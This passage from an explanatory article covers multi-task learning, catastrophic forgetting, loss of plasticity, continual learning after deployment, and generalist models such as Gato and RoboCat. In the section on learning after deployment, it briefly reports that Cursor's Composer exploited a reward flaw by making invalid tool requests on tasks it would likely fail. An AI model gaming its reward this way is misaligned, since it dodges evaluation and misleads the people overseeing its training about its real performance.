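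In small networks, a higher temperature helped the rare languages but harmed the common ones. In the larger networks, a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better for both groups. Shaham and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference came from poor settings. Xin and colleagues found something similar with 40.9 million French pairs and 0.6 million Romanian ones. A mix close to 30:70 gave the best test results in both languages, while the special methods settled near equal coefficients and did significantly worse.

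*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much larger a language model, a network trained to predict text, must be to cover more languages, and how much more text it needs. The estimates come from 774 training runs. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a network needs about 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32 per cent less text per language, because training on one language partly helps with others. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation. Four separate networks of the original size, each trained on its own group of languages, would need four times the computation and four times the weights, so training one network jointly saves a lot of storage but little computation.

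### When tasks help each other

The translation experiments show that training on several tasks can help or hurt. Researchers call the effect of learning one task on another "transfer", or "negative transfer" when it hurts.

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, made the classic case for the benefits of training one network on several tasks. One of his networks learned to steer a simulated car from a single line of 32 pixels. He then added eight outputs for related facts, such as the position of the road's edges and whether the road had one lane or two. The images and the number of training examples stayed the same, but the steering error fell by 15.9 per cent, from 0.069, the best result of any network trained only to steer, to 0.058. Among the extra tasks, predicting the brightness of the road improved by 29.6 per cent, while predicting the brightness of the area beside it did not improve.

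He repeated the test with real images of doors from a robot's camera. Training the network to predict eight extra facts about each door, such as its width, cut the error in locating the doorknob by 23.5 per cent and the error in telling single doors from double ones by 31.4 per cent. Caruana argues that learning the extra facts pushes the shared layer towards features that several tasks need. A network that must find the edges of the road is more likely to learn what an edge looks like, which also helps with steering. Features that a task doesn't need have little effect on it if its connections to them stay weak.

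The extra tasks can even use information that will be missing when people use the network. Caruana had records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and wanted to predict their risk of death using only information available before they were admitted to hospital. The results of 35 laboratory tests would only be available after admission, so he trained the network to predict them as extra outputs instead of using them as inputs. The error fell at all five risk thresholds he tried, although the improvement was statistically significant at only three.

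Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between languages in networks with 2 billion weights. They compared networks trained on an equal mix of two languages with networks trained on just one of them. A score of 0 meant that the mixed network needed exactly twice as much text to reach the same loss, since half its text was in the other language. Positive scores meant that the other language helped, and negative scores meant that it hurt. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, but the average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Transfer also often ran in only one direction.

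Shaham and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarity between languages made little difference when data was plentiful and the network was not too small. French was more useful than Chinese when there were only 118,000 Spanish pairs, but the gap closed with 15.2 million. So related tasks seem to matter most when a task has too little data of its own.

### Interference in large language models

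Tasks can coexist more easily in large networks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts examples of a rare task into the ordinary text used to train language models. The experiment measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from the ordinary text and the direction that would improve the rare task. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.10 in a network with 20 million weights, mostly from chance overlap, and below 0.0001 in a network with a billion weights. The measurements cover only one group of units, and the smaller network's figure varied widely, but the trend fits the results on translation.

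Gradients still differ in scale between tasks, however. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), Wu, Samanta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights on several tasks at once. In a mix of three kinds of mathematics, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others, equivalent to a step size 5.7 times as large. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues drew more examples from tasks with large gradients, the 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy on mathematics fell from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent. They did not test whether rescaling the gradients would help.

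Gradient surgery has had mixed results in such models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports conflicts between mathematics and chat throughout the training of a 7-billion-weight model. In a test that mixed mathematics, chat and instruction following, surgery on the whole gradient averaged 43.0, below the 44.6 for plain mixing. Surgery on each module of the network separately did better on chat than either plain mixing or training on chat alone.

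Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic and programming. Training on a mixture of all four raised the average score on each, whether the model imitated worked answers or learned by reinforcement. This result applies to mixed training, not to training on the tasks one after another. They also trained a separate copy by reinforcement on each task, and found that the weight changes for different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, with cosine similarities around 0.00001. This suggests that the tasks hardly interfere with one another, but it doesn't mean they are independent, since reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5 per cent.

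Many developers now avoid part of the problem by training a separate specialist network for each domain, such as mathematics or programming, and combining the specialists later. According to *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), several recent frontier models do this through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single "student" network generates its own answers, and the specialist in each answer's domain supplies the probabilities it would have given to every token, or piece of a word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model built this way from twelve specialists.

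The specialists can learn without interference, and the student gets detailed guidance on every token. But the student still has to fit all the domains into one set of weights, which brings back familiar problems. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* finds that the training signals differ in scale between domains and proposes normalising each one, much as PopArt does for games. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a "seesaw effect", in which changing the share of prompts given to each teacher significantly shifts the student's abilities between domains.

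Combining specialists can still reduce performance only slightly. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a model for images and text. Its developers merged the weights of several specialists, then trained the merged model with 50 updates of distillation. This closed 92 per cent of the gap between the original model and the best specialist in each domain. On tasks for robots and other physical agents, the combined model did better than the specialist, partly because the specialists in reading text and answering questions about images had learned skills that also helped with these tasks.

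## Why does a network lose old skills when it is trained on a new task?

Joint training requires examples of every task at the same time. People usually learn one thing after another, and developers often want to add a skill to an existing network. If developers train the network on the new task alone, it may quickly lose its old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Learning tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones is called continual learning, and *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes the lack of algorithms for it as a key barrier to artificial general intelligence.

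### How the old skill disappears

The earlier network, which always outputs its single weight t, has a loss of (t − 1)² on task A and (t + 1)² on task B. After training on A alone, t is 1 and A's loss is 0. If the network is then trained only on B, the slope of B's loss at t = 1 is 4, so gradient descent lowers t. A's loss plays no part in the calculation. Training ends at t = −1, where B's loss is 0 and A's loss has risen to 4.

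That network could never have done both tasks, but forgetting also happens when a solution to both exists. Suppose the output is t + u·s, where the task signal s is 1 for A and 0 for B. The weights t = −1 and u = 2 solve both tasks, giving the correct outputs of 1 for A and −1 for B. If both weights start at 0, training on A alone raises each to 0.5. The output for B is t, so training on B then moves t to −1 and leaves u at 0.5. The output for A is now −0.5 instead of 1, which gives a loss of 2.25.

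The damage depends on how much the tasks overlap. If s is 1 for A and −1 for B, as in the earlier example, training on A and then on B ends at t = 0 and u = 1. A's loss stays at 0 during training on B because the weight changes for B are at right angles to the ones that would affect A.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviewed the first decade of research on the problem and attributed most forgetting to this kind of overlap. Early researchers therefore tried to make different inputs activate different units. But overlap also lets a network apply what it learned from one case to another, and some of the networks with less overlap generalised worse.

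### Early and modern measurements

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. According to French, they trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, until it got all of them right, and then on the 17 that include a 2. Its score on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero after 15. People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but gradually.

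A network that scores zero on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. Some networks relearn the old material much faster than they first learned it, though others do not. French also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds. When the delay returned to 40 seconds, they showed no benefit from their earlier training. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. Catastrophic forgetting may therefore not be unique to artificial networks.

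Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured forgetting on sets of ten Atari games. A network practised the games one at a time and returned to some of them later. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, and the network never learned to play more than one game at a time.

### The main remedies and their costs

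We can compare three remedies using the second example, where s = 1 for A and s = 0 for B. In each case the network has already learned A, so t and u start at 0.5.

| Way of learning B | Weights afterwards | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on B alone | t = −1, u = 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Replay A's examples along with B's | t = −1, u = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalise changes to t and u | t = −0.25, u = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
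| Freeze t and u, add a weight v for B only | t = u = 0.5, v = −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which adds task A's loss back into the training objective. It is reliable, but it requires storing the old data and using extra computation to train on it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks.

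Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), needs no old examples while the network learns B. It minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply A's loss would rise if that weight changed, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to A.

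In the table, λ is 1 and both values of F are 2. The result is a poor compromise because EWC considers each weight separately. Lowering t and raising u by the same amount would not harm A, but EWC penalises both changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to matter less in large networks, which have many good solutions for B, probably including one close to the old weights. With EWC, their network learned many handwritten-digit tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently, with only a modest rise in errors. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one properly. EWC also let one network learn several Atari games, though the network also used a few weights reserved for each game and short-term replay within each game.

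Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but found that it slightly slows learning of new tasks. EWC also has to store each weight's old value and importance.

Adding a new module for each task and freezing the old ones prevents all forgetting. However, the network grows with every task, something has to select the right module for each input, and later learning cannot improve the old skills. If every task has an entirely separate module, the result is a set of separate networks joined by a switch, like the Go network and photo network.

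To save computing resources, fine-tuning can train only a small set of added weights. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large grid of weights and adds the product of two thin grids to it. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, thin grids of width 8 contain 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. Removing the added weights restores the original network exactly but also removes the new skill. While they are in place, they can still disrupt old skills. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 205 million weights on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

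### Forgetting in language models

Pre-training on varied data gives some protection against forgetting. French cites an experiment from the early 1990s in which interference disappeared after a network had first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resembled ones it already knew. According to *Thomson* (2026), today's large models usually lose particular abilities gradually, which is harder to detect than a sudden collapse. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that developers train a language model in several stages after pre-training, and that each stage can weaken what the previous one added.

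Language models also make replay easier because they can generate their own examples. Marek and colleagues trained a network with 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, the network lost its ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. In a second run, they saved a copy of the network before each new task and had it generate problems from the earlier tasks. Mixing these problems into the training eliminated forgetting without any stored data.

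The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose pre-training data is not public. When given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its pre-training data, such as the beginning of a medical paper or a fairy tale. Marek and colleagues then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on this generated text. The model learned Verilog and lost almost none of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

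Replay cannot prevent forgetting when a network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two English models with 6 million weights each, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. With replay, the first could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish. Small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run may therefore be the hardest to update. Among models that were equally good at predicting text before the update, larger ones forgot less. The survey cites an apparently opposite result, in which forgetting grew worse between 1 and 7 billion weights, but the models in that comparison did not start with equal ability.

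How much a network forgets also depends on how it is trained. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to teach a 3-billion-weight language model mathematics, science or how to use software tools, and to teach a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. As performance on the new task improved, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced them.

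They explain the difference by how much each method changes the model's answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, X and Y, and the model gives X 60 per cent of the time, Y 20 per cent and a wrong answer 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answer and keep the other two in proportion, at 75 and 25 per cent. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning all use Y, training pushes Y towards 100 per cent. Both models become always right, but the second has changed much more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is 0.22 for the first change and 1.61 for the second.

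A version of this divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, even when some weights counted more than others, as in EWC. Shenfeld and colleagues also chose labels that kept the image network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so rewards are not essential for limiting forgetting.

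In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that language models from two families forgot less with reinforcement learning, and traced this to training on the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task harms old skills, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of tasks of roughly equal difficulty. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 600 training images of each. It made 250 passes through the images, took a test on 200 new ones, and moved on to another pair without having to remember the earlier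 ones.

Dohare and colleagues found that networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. They saw this pattern with many architectures and settings.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to classify images into 5 classes, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting did not cause this decline, because the network kept training on the old classes. A third experiment used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant to walk. Even when the task never changed, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode.

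In these networks, weights often grew large and many units became inactive. A relu unit that returns 0 for every input also has a slope of 0, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces one of the least useful units with a new one. The new unit's incoming weights are random, and its outgoing weights start at 0 so that adding it doesn't change the network's output. In the 100-class experiment, continual backpropagation replaced a unit in the last layer about once every 200 updates and completely prevented the loss of plasticity. Just penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

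The failure is therefore real but not inherent in deep learning, and it may not appear over a small number of tasks. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. Richard Sutton, a co-author and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The main experiments in the 2024 paper don't establish that, because they either never tested old tasks or kept training on them.

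### Learning after deployment

Developers usually avoid both problems by not training a model after its release. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that a frontier model's weights stay fixed once it is in use, and that many researchers see this as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI. Updating on every conversation would also be risky, since malicious users could teach the model to be racist.

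*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but cannot form new long-term memories. One part of the model responds to every new token, while the weights that store long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper proposes adding weights that update at speeds between these two extremes. In its experimental model, Hope, some weights update often to adapt quickly, while others update rarely and preserve older knowledge, which can partly restore what the faster weights lose. The paper reports promising results on learning new languages and classes in sequence.

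*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a separate phase in which the model trains on its own outputs to move recent information from its context into its weights. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static.

One exception is the company Cursor, which trains its programming model Composer on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which they collect billions of tokens of use, turn users' responses into rewards, update all the weights, check for regressions and release the new version, as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the user types, went through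 such a cycle in two hours or less. Cursor reports that this model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Frequent weight updates are therefore practical in a commercial product. But these updates, which are tested before each release, improve the model at one kind of work rather than adding unrelated skills one after another. They also let the model exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail.

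### Memory without weight changes

Language models can also adapt without changing their weights. A model can learn a task from instructions or examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. An external memory extends this by saving notes or past conversations and adding the relevant ones to later inputs. Neither method can overwrite old skills, and people can read, correct or delete the notes.

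*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models learn this way. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries. A model that retains what the labels mean should need fewer queries on later questions. The labels change halfway through, so the model also has to discard outdated information.

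They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best average gain was 25.4 per cent, which means experience closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved this with the whole history kept in its input. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2 per cent. One memory system matched the full history when both used GPT-5.4, but the most expensive memory system gained only 8.6 per cent. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

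The systems often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, or overgeneralized from a few cases. Some adapted quickly but lost the benefit when conditions changed, while those using a notepad retained more but adapted less. Fixed weights prevent old skills from being overwritten, but the system still has to balance keeping old information against using new information.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes recalling a stored history from forming a new capability, and notes that many tests of memory measure only recall. A model can use a note saying that prices in a database are in cents, because it already knows how to convert them. A note is much less likely to make a model superhuman at Go, a skill that AlphaZero acquired by adjusting its weights over 21 million games. A model that can write and run programs could train a separate Go network and use it,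 but the new skill would be in that network's weights.

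## How can one network with one set of weights handle many unlike tasks?

AlphaZero's Go network cannot caption a photo, because its designers fixed the shape of its input and assigned each of its 362 move outputs to one Go move. Engineers removed this obstacle by turning different kinds of data into sequences of tokens, which one network could read and produce. They also put information about the task into the input, so that the same weights could respond differently to different tasks.

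An early example is Google's MultiModel, a single network trained on eight tasks: speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, sentence parsing and four kinds of translation (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, *One Model To Learn Them All*, 2017). Small sub-networks converted text, images and sound into a common internal form, and a large shared part did most of the computation. Each output began with a command token, such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree", which determined whether the network translated a sentence or diagrammed its grammar.

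MultiModel fell well short of the best specialised systems. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 86 per cent of test photos, compared with 95 per cent for the best system of the time. But joint training did little harm, and it helped on tasks with little data.

| Task | Accuracy per token, trained alone | Accuracy per token, trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 67% | 66% |
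| English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Speech recognition | 23% | 41% |
| Sentence parsing | 97% | 98% |

The joint network also had more weights, which may account for some of the gain. More surprisingly, adding image classification as the only other task raised the share of completely correct parses from 11.7 to 12.7 per cent. Kaiser and Gomez (2017) concluded in *MultiModel* that tasks with little data can benefit even from seemingly unrelated tasks.

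### The transformer

MultiModel combined parts from several architectures. Most later generalist models rely on one, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. Each token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which includes information about the token's position in the sequence.

An attention layer then moves information between tokens. The layer computes three new lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens to get a score for each. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, for example, their shares are about 79, 11 and 11 per cent, so the first token contributes most of the new information.

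After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer processes every token separately, using the same weights at each position. In most language models, attention at each position cannot use later tokens, and the final layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

This design takes a sequence of any length up to a maximum, and its scores depend on what the tokens contain, so it isn't tied to a 19 by 19 board. The same layers can relate words in a sentence or patches in a picture.

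### Turning unlike data into tokens

DeepMind's Gato took this approach much further than MultiModel. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captioning and conversation. They converted each kind of data as follows.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
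|---|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words from a list of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, row by row | None; a small sub-network turns each patch into an embedding |
| Button presses | One whole number each | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint positions and torques (turning forces) | A scale from −1 to 1, cut into 1,024 equal steps | 32,000 to 33,023 |

At this patch size, a photo of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Readings from a robot's joints can lie far outside the range from −1 to 1, so Reed and colleagues first compressed them with the formula

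F(x) = sign(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601).

A reading of 1 becomes 0.455 and a reading of 10 becomes 0.681, so small values get finer steps than large ones. The value 0.455 falls in step 744, counting from 0, which is token 32,744. Gato's output torques already lie between −1 and 1, so they need no compression, and a torque of 0.3 becomes token 32,665.

Gato represents button presses with the same token numbers as some pieces of words, so a token's meaning depends on its context. When Gato plays a game, the current image comes first in the sequence, then a separator, then the action. Gato produces the action one token at a time, and ordinary software converts the tokens back into a button press or a movement. The game returns a new image, and the cycle repeats.

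All 604 tasks also share one loss:

L = −Σ mₗ · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

sₗ is the token at position l, and p is the probability the network gave it based on the tokens before it. The mask mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and other observations, which leaves predictions of images and other observations out of the loss. If the recorded action was "left" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. Computing this loss requires only a recording of what someone wrote or did, while AlphaZero's loss required a winner and a search.

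### Telling the network which task it faces

An image of a game usually shows which game it is, but a picture of a robot arm with three blocks doesn't show which block to put on top. Earlier multi-task networks often used a label to specify the task. Reed and colleagues instead used a prompt, a series of tokens placed before the rest of the input. In a quarter of the training sequences, the prompt was part of another recording of the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the recording, which often showed the goal. When tested on control tasks, Gato received part of a successful demonstration and then continued in the same way.

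Prompts could select a skill already in Gato's weights, but they were much less useful for teaching it a new one. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single observation could use more than a hundred, so a prompt often covered just a few moments. In early tests on unfamiliar environments, demonstrations in the prompt made no significant difference, so adding a skill required fine-tuning.

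### What Gato could do

On a scale where random play is 0 and expert performance is 100, Gato scored above 50 on over 450 of the 604 tasks. Most of the experts were other neural networks, specialist agents that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning on the simulated tasks. Gato learned to imitate recordings of their behaviour that reached at least 80 per cent of the specialist's best sustained score. It is therefore evidence that one set of weights can store many skills, but the specialists had already discovered most of them.

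Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human on 44 of 51. On the other seven, the specialists that supplied the recordings were also below human level. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap. In a comparison of networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion weights, the larger ones did consistently better after the same amount of training. Reed and colleagues say they kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. The 51 games also made up only 9.5 per cent of Gato's training sequences, so too little training on Atari may explain part of the gap.

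Reed and colleagues also tested whether Gato's varied training helped it learn new tasks. They excluded four tasks from training, then fine-tuned 364-million-weight versions of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. The table compares these versions with a network that had no earlier training.

| New task | Earlier training on all data | Earlier training on images and text only |
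|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helpful, but no better than data from that world alone | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

Gato's developers suspect that boxing gained nothing from the earlier training because its images look so different from the other data. On a real robot, the earlier training helped a lot. All of Gato's earlier block-stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, along with some simulated ones, the full-sized Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

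Gato's captions and conversation were rudimentary, and its replies were often superficial or wrong, but it still started a public argument. In *Closer to AGI?*, Loukides (2022) reports that Gato's co-author Nando de Freitas claimed AI now needed only more scale to reach general intelligence. Loukides disagreed and pointed out that Gato was generally worse than models built for a single function.

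### From Gato to current models

After Gato, DeepMind used the same architecture for robot arms alone in *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023). DeepMind trained the network on 240 variations of tasks such as stacking blocks, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs, then fine-tuned it on 13 more. It specified each task with a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. The arms needed different numbers of control signals, which the transformer handled as action sequences of different lengths.

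Training on more varied tasks helped RoboCat, which did better than a version trained on only some of the tasks, even on those tasks. It also needed enough capacity. A version with 364 million weights was about as good at stacking as the full version, which had 1.18 billion, but much worse at harder building tasks.

RoboCat could not control an unfamiliar arm with a three-fingered hand until it was fine-tuned on demonstrations. It then lifted a gear in 56 per cent of attempts with 500 demonstrations and 86 per cent with 1,000. Even with 1,000 demonstrations, it fitted wooden shapes into matching holes in only 13 per cent of attempts.

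Fine-tuning RoboCat on a new task could damage its old skills. Bousmalis and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned copies to collect more recordings, then used replay on a large scale, training a new generalist on both these recordings and the original data.

Current generalist models combine these ideas with much larger language models. Google's Gemini models, for example, accept text, images, sound and video, and users can describe the task in ordinary language instead of supplying a command token or a goal picture. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* that developers increasingly train frontier systems on several kinds of data together from the start but keep most of the details secret.

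The older approach is to train an image network separately and attach it to a language model. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage in a separate image network. A single shared transformer did about as well for the same computation, and slightly better at small sizes. The stage at which images are introduced may matter more. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on text and images from the beginning were better at language than models that received images only after 60 per cent of their training.

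### When different kinds of data help each other

Tokens let one network accept many kinds of data, but its weights still have to suit all of them. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured how this depends on size. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and descriptions of molecules, in networks with between 8 million and 30 billion weights. For a network trained on equal amounts of two kinds, i and j, they fitted the loss with this formula:

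L(i and j) = ½[L(i) + L(j)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

L(i) and L(j) are the losses of separate networks of the same size, N is the number of weights, and D is the total number of training tokens. C is the most that training on one kind of data can improve results on the other. The last two terms measure competition between the two kinds, which shrinks as the network and the dataset grow. A, B, C, α and β differ from pair to pair.

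Suppose C is 0.10. If the competition terms add up to 0.15 in a small network, the joint loss is 0.05 higher than the average loss of two separate networks. If they add up to 0.06 in a larger network, the joint loss is 0.04 lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the competition terms equal C the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted that reaching it with the least compute would take about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 30 billion weights on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

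Larger networks also trained more evenly. Smaller ones sometimes stopped improving on one kind of data for thousands of steps while they improved on another. These results resemble earlier findings on translation, where interference between languages disappeared in larger networks. But Aghajanyan and colleagues tested only one pair, speech and text, at the predicted barrier.

Later experiments also found that size reduces competition, but their results differ on how much the data types help each other. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that adding video to a model's training, while keeping the amount of text the same, slightly improved its predictions of ordinary text. Adding captioned images made those predictions slightly worse, apparently because captions differ from ordinary writing. They also trained models to answer questions about images. A model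 trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone, whether the other data was text, captioned images or unlabelled video.

Khandelwal and colleagues found more interference in 268 training runs with text, images and sound. By their estimate, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens harms text prediction as much as removing about 51 billion of the text tokens. Sharing a network also reduces the capacity available to each kind of data. When text makes up a tenth of the training tokens, the network performs on it as if it had 66 per cent of its weights. The equivalent figure is 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for sound.

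The resulting loss shrinks as the network grows. But in Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, unlike Aghajanyan and colleagues', the lowest possible loss doesn't depend on the mixture. Where they found interference, a larger network can therefore make it negligible but cannot turn it into a benefit. Their image data came with captions, which may explain part of the difference from Tong and colleagues' video result. The two groups also represented images differently, and Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their own estimates probably depend on such choices.

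Averages like these can hide what the tasks have in common. Khandelwal and colleagues separated two uses of images and found that text helped the model describe images but made it worse at generating them. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) finds similar links within language models, where leaving out either code or mathematics slows improvement on a programming test.

A network that accepts both pictures and sound may still be unable to combine them, because some skills require training examples that contain both. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained a network on pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits. One of its tasks was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum. The network never learned to do this from separate pictures and recordings, however many it was given. With paired examples, it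 did no better than guessing until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs roughly 40,000 times, counting repeats. If all the pairs came early in training, it learned the skill and then forgot it.

### Mixture of experts

Making a network larger reduces competition but normally increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids much of this increase. It replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the network.

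MultiModel already had such layers, with 240 experts, four of which processed each input. One of Tong and colleagues' models has 256 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token. Only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion weights are active at a time.

This design lies between a fully shared network and the Go and photo networks joined by a switch. When two kinds of data activate different experts, training on one kind doesn't change the experts that only the other uses, which reduces gradient conflict. The two kinds can still share some experts and the attention layers. The router learns how much to share, so nobody has to decide this in advance.

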